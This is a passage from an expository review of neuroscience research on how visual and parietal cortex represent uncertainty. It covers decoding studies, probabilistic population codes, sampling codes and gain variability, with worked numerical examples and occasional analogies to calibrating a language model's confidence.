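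To rule this out, Walker, Cotton and colleagues sorted the trials into narrow bins by orientation and swapped the shapes of the likelihood functions among trials in the same bin. Each trial kept its own best estimate but received the uncertainty from another trial with nearly the same stimulus. This preserved any relationship between shape and orientation but broke the link between shape and choice on individual trials. If the gain had come from orientation alone, it should have remained, but after the shuffle the full-likelihood model did worse than the fixed-uncertainty model.

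An invented example with three trials shows why the sign can reverse. All three trials have the same grating and a best estimate 8 degrees from the mean, but their decoded widths differ. The monkey chooses the better answer each time. The last three columns give the probability of its choice, calculated as in the first table.

| Decoded SD | Choice | With the trial's own SD | With a fixed SD of 5° | With a shuffled SD |
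|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | Wide | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.41 (10°) |
| 5° | Narrow | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.29 (2°) |
| 10° | Narrow | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 (5°) |
| Sum of logarithms | | −1.48 | −2.00 | −2.72 |

The trial's own width gives the best score, and a fixed width is better than a width from the wrong trial. A model that uses the shuffled widths moves its boundary on every trial in ways unrelated to the monkey's choice. The reversal in the real data fits this pattern. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the full-likelihood model did better before shuffling merely because its functions could vary more in shape, since the shuffled functions were just as varied.

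The shuffle also rules out contrast as a confound, because the swaps were between trials with the same contrast. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, conclude from the experiment that V1 carries uncertainty about orientation, not just the contrast that the experimenters used to vary it. The variation that predicted the choices arose inside the animal, so an analysis of the images alone could not have found it.

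### Which neurons carry the uncertainty

Walker, Cotton and colleagues examined whether the brain represents an estimate and its reliability in different groups of neurons, and found that the same channels tended to matter for both the mean of the decoded likelihood and its width. They used attribution analysis, which estimates how much each input to a network contributes to its output. One simple version changes an input slightly and measures how much the output changes.

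A probabilistic population code predicts this result, because the same spikes determine both the best estimate and the spread. But the evidence is indirect, because the analysis describes how the decoder used the recordings. When two channels carry similar signals, a network can rely on either and decode equally well. The electrodes also covered only part of V1, so other brain areas could have neurons that specialise in uncertainty.

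### Explanations that remain open

The experimenters recorded the activity but did not change it, so they could not establish that it caused the choices. Walker and colleagues (2023) mention attention as a possible confound even when the stimulus is fixed. A monkey that briefly loses concentration might have weaker responses in V1 and also choose differently, without the weaker responses causing the different choice. V1 also receives feedback from higher areas, so a decision already forming elsewhere might alter the activity from which the researchers decoded the likelihood. The shuffle would break these links just as it would break a causal link from V1 to the choice. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to alter the decoded uncertainty directly without changing the best estimate, and see whether the monkey's boundary moved as predicted.

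The decoder was given the true orientation on every training trial and could use any pattern in the spike counts that helped, so it is not a model of how the rest of the brain reads V1. Its success in predicting choices suggests that the information it extracted overlaps with what the monkeys used, but the monkeys need not have computed a likelihood function. Koblinger and colleagues point out that a system without any representation of probability can learn to perform any decision task if it trains for long enough. Over more than 100,000 trials, the monkeys had time to learn a direct mapping from visual activity to the two targets. Koblinger and colleagues recommend testing whether subjects adapt immediately to a new task or new rewards, which a learned mapping of this kind would not allow. The monkeys also had to judge orientation itself, so the experiment does not show whether V1 carries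 uncertainty about features that are irrelevant to the task.

The overall distribution of orientations stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether V1 represents the likelihood or the posterior. With a single known prior, each function can be calculated from the other, so the decoder could have worked equally well in either case. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, experiments with only one prior cannot settle the question. Settling it requires recordings of responses to the same stimuli under different priors.

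## Reported confidence compared with uncertainty decoded from cortex

The monkeys in that experiment revealed their uncertainty only through the category they chose. People can also state how sure they are, so researchers can compare a person's report with a distribution decoded from the same person's brain. Most of these comparisons use fMRI, which needs no surgery. But each voxel contains many neurons, so the measurements are much coarser than electrode recordings.

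### Decoding a distribution from voxels

Van Bergen, Ma, Pratte and Jehee introduced the method in *Sensory uncertainty decoded from visual cortex predicts behavior* (2015). Eighteen people lay in a scanner and looked at faint gratings, each shown for 1.5 seconds. Several seconds after each grating disappeared, a line appeared, and they turned it to match the orientation they remembered. The researchers measured the response of each voxel in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3 before the line appeared.

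Their model treats the response of voxel i as a tuning curve plus noise:

b_i = f_i(s) + ε_i, where f_i(s) = Σ W_ik g_k(s)

The g_k are eight bell-shaped curves, evenly spaced over the possible orientations. They stand for groups of neurons with different preferences, and the weights W_ik describe how much each group contributes to the voxel. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, so the probability of the whole pattern b is

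p(b|s) ∝ exp(−½ (b − f(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − f(s)))

With a flat prior, Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior for each trial. The posterior's mean is the decoded estimate, and its standard deviation is the decoded uncertainty.

The difficult part is C. A set of 500 voxels has 124,750 pairs, each with its own noise correlation, but each person completed only 180 to 324 trials. Van Bergen, Ma and colleagues therefore assumed a simple structure:

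C = ρττᵀ + (1 − ρ) diag(τ²) + σ²WWᵀ

Here τ lists the size of the noise in each voxel. The first term describes noise common to all voxels, and the second describes noise private to each one. The third describes noise in the eight groups of neurons themselves, which makes voxels that draw on the same group rise and fall together. Apart from the tuning weights, the only parameters are ρ, σ and the entries of τ, one per voxel.

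### Why correlated noise spoils the width

When several voxels that prefer the same stimulus respond strongly together, that stimulus may have been on the screen, or a single noise fluctuation may have raised all their responses. A decoder that treats the voxels' noise as independent does not account for the second possibility.

Suppose ten voxels all prefer vertical stripes. Each voxel's average response is 1 to vertical stripes and 0 to horizontal ones, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The two orientations are equally common. On one trial, all ten responses equal 1. Vertical is the best guess whether the noise is independent across voxels or every pair has a noise correlation of 0.2, but the probability of vertical is 0.99 in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

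Noise shared by voxels with unrelated preferences does less harm, because the resulting pattern does not resemble the response to any particular orientation. Van Bergen and Jehee (2017), in *Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of noise in simulations with 500 voxels and ten artificial observers. Half of the correlated noise depended on how similar the voxels' tuning curves were, and half did not. Because the data were simulated, they could calculate the correct posterior for each of 1,000 trials per observer.

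The decoder that assumed independence gave posteriors that were much too narrow. Its estimates were still fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.61 between the true and decoded orientations, but the rank correlation between the correct and decoded uncertainty was only 0.32. Modelling the noise unrelated to tuning made no significant difference. Modelling the tuning-related noise raised the rank correlation to about 0.8 and made the posteriors almost identical to the correct ones.

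Overconfidence by a constant factor would not have lowered the rank correlation, so the independent decoder must also have misranked the trials by uncertainty. Both its calibration and its discrimination, as those terms are used for confidence scores, were therefore worse.

Van Bergen and Jehee found in the recordings from the 18 people that voxels with similar tuning did share more noise. This generally remained true after they accounted for the distance between voxels, which matters because head movements can affect neighbouring voxels together. Modelling this noise raised the correlation between presented and decoded orientations from 0.57 to 0.69. The effect on uncertainty was larger. When they sorted each person's trials into four groups by decoded width, the average width in a group correlated at 0.91 with the scatter of the decoder's estimates. The independent decoder did not capture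 this relationship. The 0.91 correlation is for group averages, and the decoded width on any single trial is much less dependable.

### From decoded width to behaviour

A wide posterior may only reflect a noisy scan, and scanner noise can't affect what a person perceives, so behaviour is the more important test. In the 2015 study, people's reports were more scattered and their systematic errors were larger when the decoded posterior was wide.

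Differences between stimuli could produce part of this link. People judge vertical and horizontal stripes more precisely than oblique ones, and the decoded posteriors are also slightly narrower for them. In later data from 32 people in Jehee's laboratory, the correlation between decoded uncertainty and the variability of people's reports was 0.13. Controlling for orientation reduced it to about 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.21, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

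*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) gives stronger support from a similar test with moving stimuli, which controlled for differences between directions and between people. Decoded uncertainty still predicted the scatter of reports, with a Bayes factor of 157, meaning the data were 157 times more probable if the effect existed than if it did not. Overall brain response strength, head motion and eye position could not explain the result. The decoded distributions also had two peaks, so a single width can be a poor summary of what someone considers possible.

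Experimenters can also change the uncertainty on purpose. In *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, people judged gratings with contrasts of 1%, 5% and 10%. The decoded distributions were wider at lower contrast, and these changes predicted behaviour.

However, scattered reports do not establish that a person has any access to the uncertainty, because noisy visual activity would scatter the reports even if the rest of the brain treated every signal as equally reliable. Better evidence comes from tasks in which a well-informed observer would give uncertain evidence less weight. For example, people's reports of a grating's orientation depend partly on the gratings they saw before it. In 2019, van Bergen and Jehee found that this influence was consistent with people giving less weight to a grating when its decoded uncertainty is high.

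De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, applied similar reasoning to amounts of money. Thirty people chose between a certain payoff and a gamble with a 55% chance of a larger one. Both payoffs appeared as clouds of coins, one after the other, so people had to remember the first. A Bayesian observer moves a noisy estimate towards the average amount. If payoffs averaged 15 Swiss francs with a standard deviation of 6, an observation of 28 francs would become an estimate of 25.4 with noise of 3 francs, but 21.5 with noise of 6. If remembering a payoff adds noise, a large gamble would seem less attractive when the person had to remember it, and a small one more attractive. As predicted, when the gamble came first, participants leaned towards it at the lowest stakes and away from it at the highest.

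The researchers also decoded the payoffs from the right intraparietal cortex, an area that responds to number. When this area represented a payoff more noisily, participants chose less consistently and were less neutral towards risk. The study extends the approach beyond early visual cortex, but the participants' choices reflected their uncertainty only indirectly.

One way to check a decoded spread is to compare it with the decoder's error on each trial. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would correlate only weakly with the size of these errors, because the size of a single error depends heavily on chance. If errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 on half the trials and 7 on the rest, the correlation between the true standard deviation and the size of the error would be 0.33.

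### Asking people how sure they are

Jehee's group had the 32 people mentioned above turn a bar to match each grating and then mark on a continuous scale how confident they were in their answer. An estimate of orientation is almost never exactly right, so confidence in this task concerns the likely size of the error. For a Gaussian posterior, the best estimate has a 68% chance of being within 5 degrees of the truth if the standard deviation is 5 degrees, and a 38% chance if it is 10 degrees.

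The researchers compared a Bayesian model, in which confidence depends on the width of the posterior, with models in which people use a shortcut. For example, people could report high confidence whenever the stripes looked close to vertical or horizontal, because they judge those orientations more precisely. Both accounts predict higher confidence for those orientations, but only the Bayesian account predicts that confidence will vary with the decoded width when the orientation stays the same. The researchers found this relationship, and it was reasonably robust to the number of voxels they included.

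Reported confidence had no significant correlation with the average response of the visual areas, so people were not just reporting how strongly their visual cortex had responded. This is evidence against the simplest probabilistic population code, in which more spikes mean a narrower posterior, but it is weak because fMRI does not measure spikes directly. Eye position and blinks did not explain confidence either.

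Activity in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex varied with both the decoded uncertainty and the reported confidence. When the researchers accounted for this activity, the correlation between uncertainty and confidence weakened. That would happen if these regions helped turn the visual signal into a report, but the scans alone cannot establish the direction of influence.

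The decoded width in these data was a very noisy measure. Across single trials, it had a correlation of only 0.025 with how far the stripes were from vertical or horizontal, even though orientation clearly affected people's precision. This much noise would hide most of the relationship between confidence and cortical uncertainty, even if people's reports followed that uncertainty closely. A small correlation between the two therefore does not show that people ignored the uncertainty in their visual cortex.

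### A separate computation of confidence

In that experiment, a narrower posterior always justified more confidence. In a choice between two options, confidence also depends on how far the estimate is from the boundary between them. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2025) trained macaques to judge the orientation of ambiguous stimuli and to report their confidence in each judgement. They recorded population activity in V1 and used decoders to relate it to both reports. Confidence and choice were related to V1 activity in different ways.

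To see why one would expect this, suppose the monkey has to decide whether stripes tilt left or right of vertical, and the posterior is Gaussian.

| Best estimate | SD | Choice | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° right | 2° | Right | 0.84 |
| 2° right | 8° | Right | 0.60 |
| 8° right | 8° | Right | 0.84 |
| 8° left | 8° | Left | 0.84 |

Uncertainty does not change the best choice between left and right tilts, but the probability of being right depends on the distance from vertical divided by the standard deviation. A decoder that only predicted choices could not separate the first two rows, and one that only measured the standard deviation could not separate the second and third. A weighted sum of activity that increases with rightward tilt would also fail as a measure of confidence, because confidence should be high for a clear tilt in either direction.

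Boundy-Singer and colleagues conclude that areas downstream of V1 carry out two different computations. The choice comes from estimating the most likely interpretation of the sensory response, and confidence comes from evaluating whether that response will produce a reliable decision. They inferred this from how activity recorded in V1 related to the two reports, and did not observe the downstream computations directly.

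If confidence depends on a separate computation, an error in that computation can change confidence without changing the choice. Suppose the downstream areas overestimate the standard deviation in the first row as 4 degrees. The monkey still chooses right, but its confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.69. A decoder that recovered the correct posterior from V1 would be better calibrated than the monkey's report.

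Human behaviour also suggests that this computation is only approximately Bayesian. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, used two categorisation tasks in which Bayesian confidence depends on sensory uncertainty in a specific way. People took their uncertainty into account, but simple heuristics described their reports better than the Bayesian model did. For example, a person might require a fixed amount of extra evidence for each additional unit of uncertainty, without calculating a probability. The result held when Adler and Ma changed the task, the source of uncertainty and the way people responded. In other perceptual experiments, people who learned how difficult the trials would be barely changed how much evidence they needed before reporting high confidence, although an ideal observer would have adjusted it.

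These findings are compatible with the fMRI results. Confidence can track the decoded width even if people convert width into confidence by the wrong rule. Their reports would then rank their answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated. The ranking would also be worse if the rule changed from trial to trial or if people used the scale inconsistently.

A confidence report can also draw on information that the recorded area lacks. Someone who notices a slip of the hand can report low confidence even though the posterior in visual cortex was narrow. In such cases the report predicts whether the answer is correct better than the decoded uncertainty does, so a mismatch between the two is not necessarily an error in the report. The same could be true of a language model's stated confidence.

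### Probability and confidence in different codes

How a brain area represents uncertainty also affects which methods can find it. Foucault, Bounmy and colleagues (2025), in *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*, scanned 26 people while they watched sequences of 420 stimuli, each A or B. The participants had to track the probability of A, which changed at unpredictable times. About once every 22 stimuli, they reported their estimate and how confident they were in it.

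Participants' probability estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 with those of an ideal learner, but for confidence the correlation was only 0.16. Because participants rarely gave reports, the researchers used the ideal learner's values to analyse the scans. The neural results on confidence therefore concern the ideal learner's confidence, which often differed from what participants reported.

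Foucault and colleagues fitted two models to each voxel. The linear model assumes that activity steadily rises or falls with the quantity of interest. The flexible model combines overlapping bumps into a tuning curve of almost any smooth shape. With the flexible model, they found a code for the probability of the next event in the dorsolateral prefrontal and intraparietal cortex. This code was highly non-monotonic, meaning that activity did not simply rise or fall with probability, and different voxels responded to different ranges of probability. The code for confidence was mostly monotonic. Simulations indicated that the method was not biased towards finding this difference.

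The result may explain why some earlier studies found no linear correlation between brain activity and probability. A voxel that responds most to a probability of 0.5 could respond equally to 0.2 and 0.8, so its activity might have no overall correlation with probability. Someone who tested a language model's activations one at a time could miss a probability for the same reason.

A linear decoder that combines many voxels does not have this problem. The table shows three idealised groups of voxels, each with a different preferred probability.

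| Probability of A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the three activities by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and adding the results gives the correct probability in every row, even though group 2 is most active in the middle of the range. Foucault and colleagues note that linear classifiers can perform well whether tuning curves are monotonic, bell-shaped or more complex. A linear decoder's success is therefore not evidence that any single voxel's activity increases with probability.

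The shape of the code matters when researchers use a decoder outside its training range. If they trained it only on probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 in this example, group 3 would never be active, so the decoder could not learn what that group's activity means and would probably fail at 0.9. With a monotonic code, the voxels that were active during training would keep changing in the same direction, so a linear decoder would have a better chance of extrapolating. A probe trained on a language model's answers to easy questions could have the same problem on hard ones if the model used a different set of activations for low probabilities of being right.

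## Sampling codes, and the attempt to tell likelihood from posterior coding

In a probabilistic population code, the spikes of many neurons over a short period specify a whole distribution. In an alternative theory, called a sampling code, the activity at any moment represents one possible interpretation of the scene, and uncertainty appears as variation from one moment to the next. Someone who measured the wrong feature of the activity could therefore miss the uncertainty. The two theories also usually differ on whether early sensory areas represent the likelihood or the posterior, and the recordings from monkey visual cortex could not settle that question.

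### Activity patterns as random draws

Hoyer and Hyvärinen, in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior* (2002), took the idea from Monte Carlo methods, which engineers use when a distribution is too complicated to calculate. A program draws many random samples from the distribution and uses their average to approximate its mean and their scatter to approximate its width.

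In the visual version of the theory, each neuron represents how strongly one small image element is present, such as an edge at a particular place and angle. The population's activity at one moment is one sample, a combination of edges that could have produced the image. Over time, the population should produce each combination in proportion to its posterior probability. If a blurred line could be edge A or edge B but probably not both, the neurons for A and B would tend to be active at different times. Their average activities would not show this, because the averages could be the same if the two edges always occurred together.

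A sampling code makes it easy to remove an unwanted variable, which is harder in a probabilistic population code. A later brain area that needs only information about edge A can ignore all the other neurons, since the samples for A already follow the right distribution.

The samples could come one after another from the same neurons, or all at once from a pool of neurons with the same tuning. A pool is faster but needs many more cells. Hoyer and Hyvärinen saw weak evidence for sampling over time in how people perceive ambiguous figures. For example, people see the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, alternately in two orientations. If one interpretation is slightly more natural, they see it for longer. Many neurons in higher visual areas change their activity along with the perception.

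Hoyer and Hyvärinen also simulated 80 neurons that drew 1,000 samples for each of 50 patches of natural images. The variance of each neuron's responses rose with their mean, as it does in the cortex, although the exact relationship did not match recordings. The simulation showed that sampling could produce a pattern similar to one that researchers had taken as a sign of meaningless noise.

### The cost in samples

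A sampling code needs time to convey uncertainty. If someone estimates the variance of a Gaussian distribution from n independent samples, the typical relative error is about

√(2/(n − 1))

*Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) treats values of a neuron's membrane potential (the voltage across its membrane) taken about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples. The table uses this interval, and its last column gives the extra squared error from estimating with the average of the samples instead of the exact posterior mean.

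| Samples | Time | Typical error in the variance | Extra squared error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 47% | 10% |
| 51 | 1 s | 20% | 2% |
| 201 | 4 s | 10% | 0.5% |

Measuring the uncertainty of an estimate well therefore takes many more samples than making a good estimate. Unlikely possibilities are especially easy to miss, because one with a posterior probability of 1% would be absent from ten samples about 90% of the time. Twenty groups of neurons that sampled independently could produce 200 samples in 0.2 seconds, but this would require twenty times as many neurons. Haefner and colleagues describe several proposals for faster sampling, including some that rely on oscillations in the network.

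An experimenter can collect more samples by repeating the stimulus, but this gives the average uncertainty for that stimulus, not the uncertainty on a particular trial. An overseer who asks a language model the same question several times also faces sampling error. If the model would give a certain answer 70% of the time, the share of ten attempts that give that answer would typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points.

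### Activity in the dark

The visual cortex remains active in darkness. If its activity consists of samples from a posterior, this spontaneous activity should consist of samples from the prior, because darkness provides no evidence about the features of a scene and the posterior therefore equals the prior. In Brandeis University's *In dark, researchers get a glimpse of how brain sees*, Pietro Berkes and Gergő Orbán compare this to gradually dimming a photograph. As the details fade, the visual system has to rely more on what it expects to see.

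The interpretation leads to a prediction about activity in the light. If the brain's model of the world is accurate, then

average of p(features | image) over all images = p(features)

For example, a feature might be present in 20% of natural scenes. If its probability is 0.35 for half of all images and 0.05 for the other half, the average is 0.20, which matches how often the feature occurs. A different average would mean the probabilities were miscalibrated. For samples, the rule means that each pattern of activity should be as common in darkness as it is, on average, when the animal views natural scenes.

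Berkes, Orbán, Máté Lengyel and József Fiser tested this prediction in ferrets of different ages. A conference abstract from 2009, *Matching spontaneous and evoked activity in V1*, describes recordings from 14 awake animals between 29 and 151 days old. The ferrets watched a movie or sat in darkness while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. In each 2-millisecond bin, an electrode either picked up a spike or did not, which gives 65,536 possible patterns. The researchers compared the distributions of patterns in the two conditions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

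D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In animals with mature vision, the divergence was less than 1.5% of the minimum cost of encoding the activity. The match improved with visual experience, and it came from the way activity was correlated across electrodes, not just from similar firing rates.

The full study, *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model* (2011), confirmed that the similarity increased with age and found that it was specific to natural scenes. Artificial patterns evoked activity that was less like the activity in darkness. This comparison matters because a ferret's brain matures in many ways, so an increase with age alone would be weak evidence that the animal had learned what scenes look like. *Neural activity as samples* (Berkes, David and colleagues, 2010) reported similar evidence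 from the auditory cortex.

Part of the match could have a simpler explanation. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (Okun, Yger and Harris, 2013) defended an analysis based on the population rate, the combined activity of all the neurons at one moment. If the whole population is sometimes more active and sometimes less active, patterns with many active neurons will be fairly common both in darkness and in light. The two distributions could then look alike even if the brain had no model of visual scenes. The difference between natural and artificial images is harder to explain this way, although the two kinds of image might also affect the population rate differently.

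Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015), in *Where's the Noise?*, found that a simulated network with no randomness could develop key features of spontaneous activity and neural variability through learning. These features can therefore arise without a built-in source of noise, so finding them in the brain is not strong evidence for sampling. The result does not refute the sampling theory, because a deterministic process can produce values that work as random samples, as computers do when they generate pseudo-random numbers. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* describes one way a network could learn such features. In its model, spiking neurons adjust their connections to reduce the mismatch between activity driven by stimuli and activity driven from within the network. The network's spontaneous activity then replays past experiences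 with about the right probabilities.

### Less variability for clearer images

The sampling theory also predicts how responses to a repeated image should vary. Orbán and colleagues assume that the brain models an image patch as

image = z × Σ (strength of feature i × feature i) + noise

where z is the contrast. At low contrast, the image provides little evidence about the features, so the posterior remains close to the prior and the samples vary widely. At high contrast, the samples should cluster around values that depend on the image.

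In an example with one feature, the feature's strength has a prior variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the brain knows the contrast z. The posterior variance is then 0.25/(z² + 0.25), which falls as the contrast rises.

| Contrast z | Variance across repeats of one image | Variance of the average response across images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
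| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

As contrast rises, responses to the same image vary less, and average responses to different images move further apart. The total variance stays equal to the variance in darkness, which also follows from the rule that the average posterior equals the prior.

Orbán and colleagues took most of their model's parameters from the statistics of natural images. Only four were free, all of them used to convert samples into membrane potentials and firing rates. The researchers tuned three of these to neural data and kept the same values throughout. They compared the model with recordings from V1 in cats and macaques. As the model predicted, variability fell when a stimulus appeared and fell further at higher contrast, even for orientations to which a neuron hardly responded. Changing the orientation mostly affected the average response.

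Larger spike counts usually vary more, so the researchers also compared the Fano factor (variance divided by mean) for responses with matched means. In awake macaques, the Fano factor was still lower at high contrast (p < 0.0001), so neither the higher firing rate nor anaesthesia could explain the effect. But contrast also changes much else about visual processing, and many theories could explain why a strong input makes neurons more consistent.

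Hoyer and Hyvärinen proposed that responses to a stimulus should vary less when context makes it less ambiguous. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a model in which the input x is the product of a local feature g and a global factor ν, such as contrast. If x is 10 and ν is probably between 1 and 2, then g is probably between 5 and 10. If ν is probably between 4 and 5, then g is probably between 2 and 2.5, so it is smaller and more certain. A neuron that represents g should therefore respond less and vary less when the surrounding image suggests a high ν, even if the input from its own part of the image stays the same.

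Festa and colleagues first examined 261 neurons from anaesthetised macaques shown small and large patches of natural images. The small patches were about the size of a receptive field, the region of the visual field to which a neuron responds directly. The average Fano factor was 1.22 for small patches and 1.15 for large ones. In 127 neurons, the Fano factor differed significantly between the two sizes, and in 91.3% of those it was lower for the large patches.

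They then showed patches of many sizes to an awake macaque and recorded from 86 neurons. The Fano factor fell by 18.7% as the patch grew from half the size of the receptive field to its full size, and by another 5.7% when the patch grew to twice that size. The average response instead rose until the patch filled the receptive field and then fell, so the researchers could compare small and large patches that produced about the same number of spikes. The Fano factor was 25.7% lower for the large ones.

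These results are better evidence for the theory than the effect of contrast, because the extra part of the image made neurons more consistent without making them fire more. But the agreement is only qualitative, because the model predicted a larger drop in variability from small to large patches than the anaesthetised animals showed. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* extends the model to variability shared between pairs of neurons.

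### Gain variability as the signal

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, also argue that variability carries uncertainty, but they do not treat each response as a guess about the image. In their model, a neuron's average response represents the stimulus, while its gain fluctuates around 1. The size of these fluctuations represents uncertainty. If the mean spike count is m and the standard deviation of the gain is σ_G, the variance of the count is

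m + σ_G² m²

The Fano factor is then 1 + σ_G² m, so it depends on both gain variability and the mean spike count m. A neuron with σ_G = 0.2 and a mean of 40 spikes has a Fano factor of 2.6. If a less clear stimulus doubles σ_G to 0.4 but reduces the mean to 10 spikes, the Fano factor is still 2.6.

Hénaff and colleagues analysed recordings from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 of macaques that viewed mixtures of drifting gratings. The experimenters had made orientation more uncertain by lowering the contrast or by mixing gratings with a wider range of directions. The researchers measured uncertainty by how little information each neuron's responses gave about orientation. Gain variability increased with both manipulations, and its median correlation with uncertainty was 0.49. The Fano factor was almost unrelated to uncertainty, with an average correlation of −0.06.

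They also compared images of natural textures with noise images that had no clear texture. The noise images raised gain variability in V2, where neurons respond to texture, but not in V1, where they do not. Gain variability therefore follows uncertainty about the feature that an area represents, whether that uncertainty comes from low contrast or from mixed directions. These findings address specificity and invariance, two of the criteria that Walker and colleagues set for a signal of uncertainty, but they do not show that the animals' behaviour depends on gain variability.

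Divisive normalisation could produce the effect. If the circuit divides each neuron's input by the summed activity of its neighbours, any noise in that sum matters less when the sum is large. Doubling the denominator would halve the gain variability. High contrast increases the sum and so makes the gain more stable. This explanation doesn't require the circuit to draw samples from any distribution.

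The speed of the fluctuations also separates the two theories. A sampling code that used the same neurons over time would need their responses to change quickly, but Hénaff and colleagues found that gain changes slowly. A later brain area would therefore take too long to estimate gain variability from one neuron and would have to compare many neurons at the same moment. In simulations, a decoder that did this recovered both the orientation and the gain variability from a brief response. A sampling code could coexist with slow changes in gain, but those changes would add variability that did not come from the samples.

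### One population, two descriptions

Whether a recording supports sampling also depends on what the neurons represent. Haefner and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of motion area MT that found no extra variability for stimuli whose velocity was more ambiguous. This result contradicts the sampling theory if MT neurons represent velocity, but they may instead represent the presence of simple elements of motion.

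The same problem affects V1. If its neurons drew samples of orientation, higher contrast should make their tuning curves narrower, because the samples would cluster more tightly around the true orientation. Instead, the curves become taller and keep about the same width. However, neurons that drew samples of the strength of small image elements should behave in roughly the same way. As Haefner and colleagues explain, Shivkumar and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a code looks like a probabilistic population code to someone who interprets it as a code for orientation.

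The next example shows how this can happen. A neuron represents a small vertical edge. In each 20-millisecond window, it fires with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the edge is present. This probability is 0.8 when an experimenter shows a vertical grating and 0.4 when the experimenter shows a tilted one. The two gratings are equally common. If the neuron fires r times in ten windows, the log-odds that the grating is vertical are

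r ln(0.8/0.4) + (10 − r) ln(0.2/0.6) = r ln 6 − 10 ln 3

With seven spikes, the brain's samples give a probability of about 0.7 that the edge is present. From the same spikes, the experimenter can calculate a probability of 0.83 that the grating is vertical. The experimenter's formula is a weighted sum of spike counts, as in a probabilistic population code, and with many independent neurons the sum would have one term for each neuron. The formula matches that code exactly only at a fixed contrast, because a different contrast would change the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and therefore the weights.

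The two probabilities also change differently over time. With 70 spikes in 100 windows, the experimenter would be almost certain that the grating was vertical, while the brain's estimate for the edge would still be 0.7. The experimenter could therefore learn little about the brain's uncertainty about the edge from a very narrow decoded distribution over gratings.

In *Bayesian encoding and decoding as distinct perspectives on neural coding* (2023), Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues generalize this distinction. Theories of Bayesian encoding describe how neurons could carry out inference in the brain's own model of the world, while theories of Bayesian decoding describe how someone, or another part of the brain, could use the neurons' activity to learn about a stimulus. Both kinds of theory can be true of the same neurons. For example, the orientation likelihoods that Walker, Cotton and colleagues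 decoded from V1 are compatible with a population that draws samples of image elements.

### Changing the prior between contexts

A decoder can still test one difference between the theories, as long as the experimenter chooses in advance which quantity to decode. The neurons' response to a grating should depend on which orientations the animal expects if they represent the posterior, but not if they represent the likelihood of each orientation. Po-Chen Kuo and Edgar Walker base an experimental design on this difference in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*. An animal learns two contexts with different distributions of orientations, and a cue indicates which context applies. The researchers then train a likelihood decoder and a posterior decoder on the recordings and compare their errors.

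In a simple case, every grating tilts left or right. Right tilts make up half of the trials in context A and a fifth of those in context B, and the two contexts are equally common. On some trials, the evidence is four times as probable under a right tilt as under a left tilt.

| Context | Prior for a right tilt | True posterior | Posterior from a decoder blind to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
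| B | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

If the neurons represent the likelihood, they respond to this evidence in the same way in both contexts. The likelihood decoder returns a ratio of 4:1, and multiplying by the prior for the current context gives the true posterior. The posterior decoder has to produce its answer from the response alone, so it gives the same answer in both contexts. The best it can do is to use the average prior of 0.35:

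(4 × 0.35) / (4 × 0.35 + 0.65) = 0.68

Kuo and Walker call the expected difference in the decoders' errors the information gap. For a population that represents the likelihood, this gap is the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the context-blind one. If the evidence favours the correct tilt by 4:1 on 80% of trials and the wrong tilt by 4:1 on the rest, the gap is about 0.034 nats per trial (nats measure information using natural logarithms).

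The context-blind posterior would pass a calibration check on the combined data, since 68% of the gratings that produce this evidence tilt right. But it is too low by 12 percentage points in context A and too high by 18 in context B. A probe trained on questions from several sources could have the same fault if the language model was right more often on some sources than on others and its activations did not reveal the source.

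### Why posterior coding is harder to detect

When the neurons in the example represent the posterior, the information gap is zero, so the decoders' roles do not simply reverse. These neurons would have four different responses, for posteriors of 0.80 and 0.20 in context A and of 0.50 and 0.06 in context B. The likelihood decoder can learn that 0.80 and 0.50 both correspond to a likelihood ratio of 4:1, and that the other two correspond to 1:4, so it makes no extra errors.

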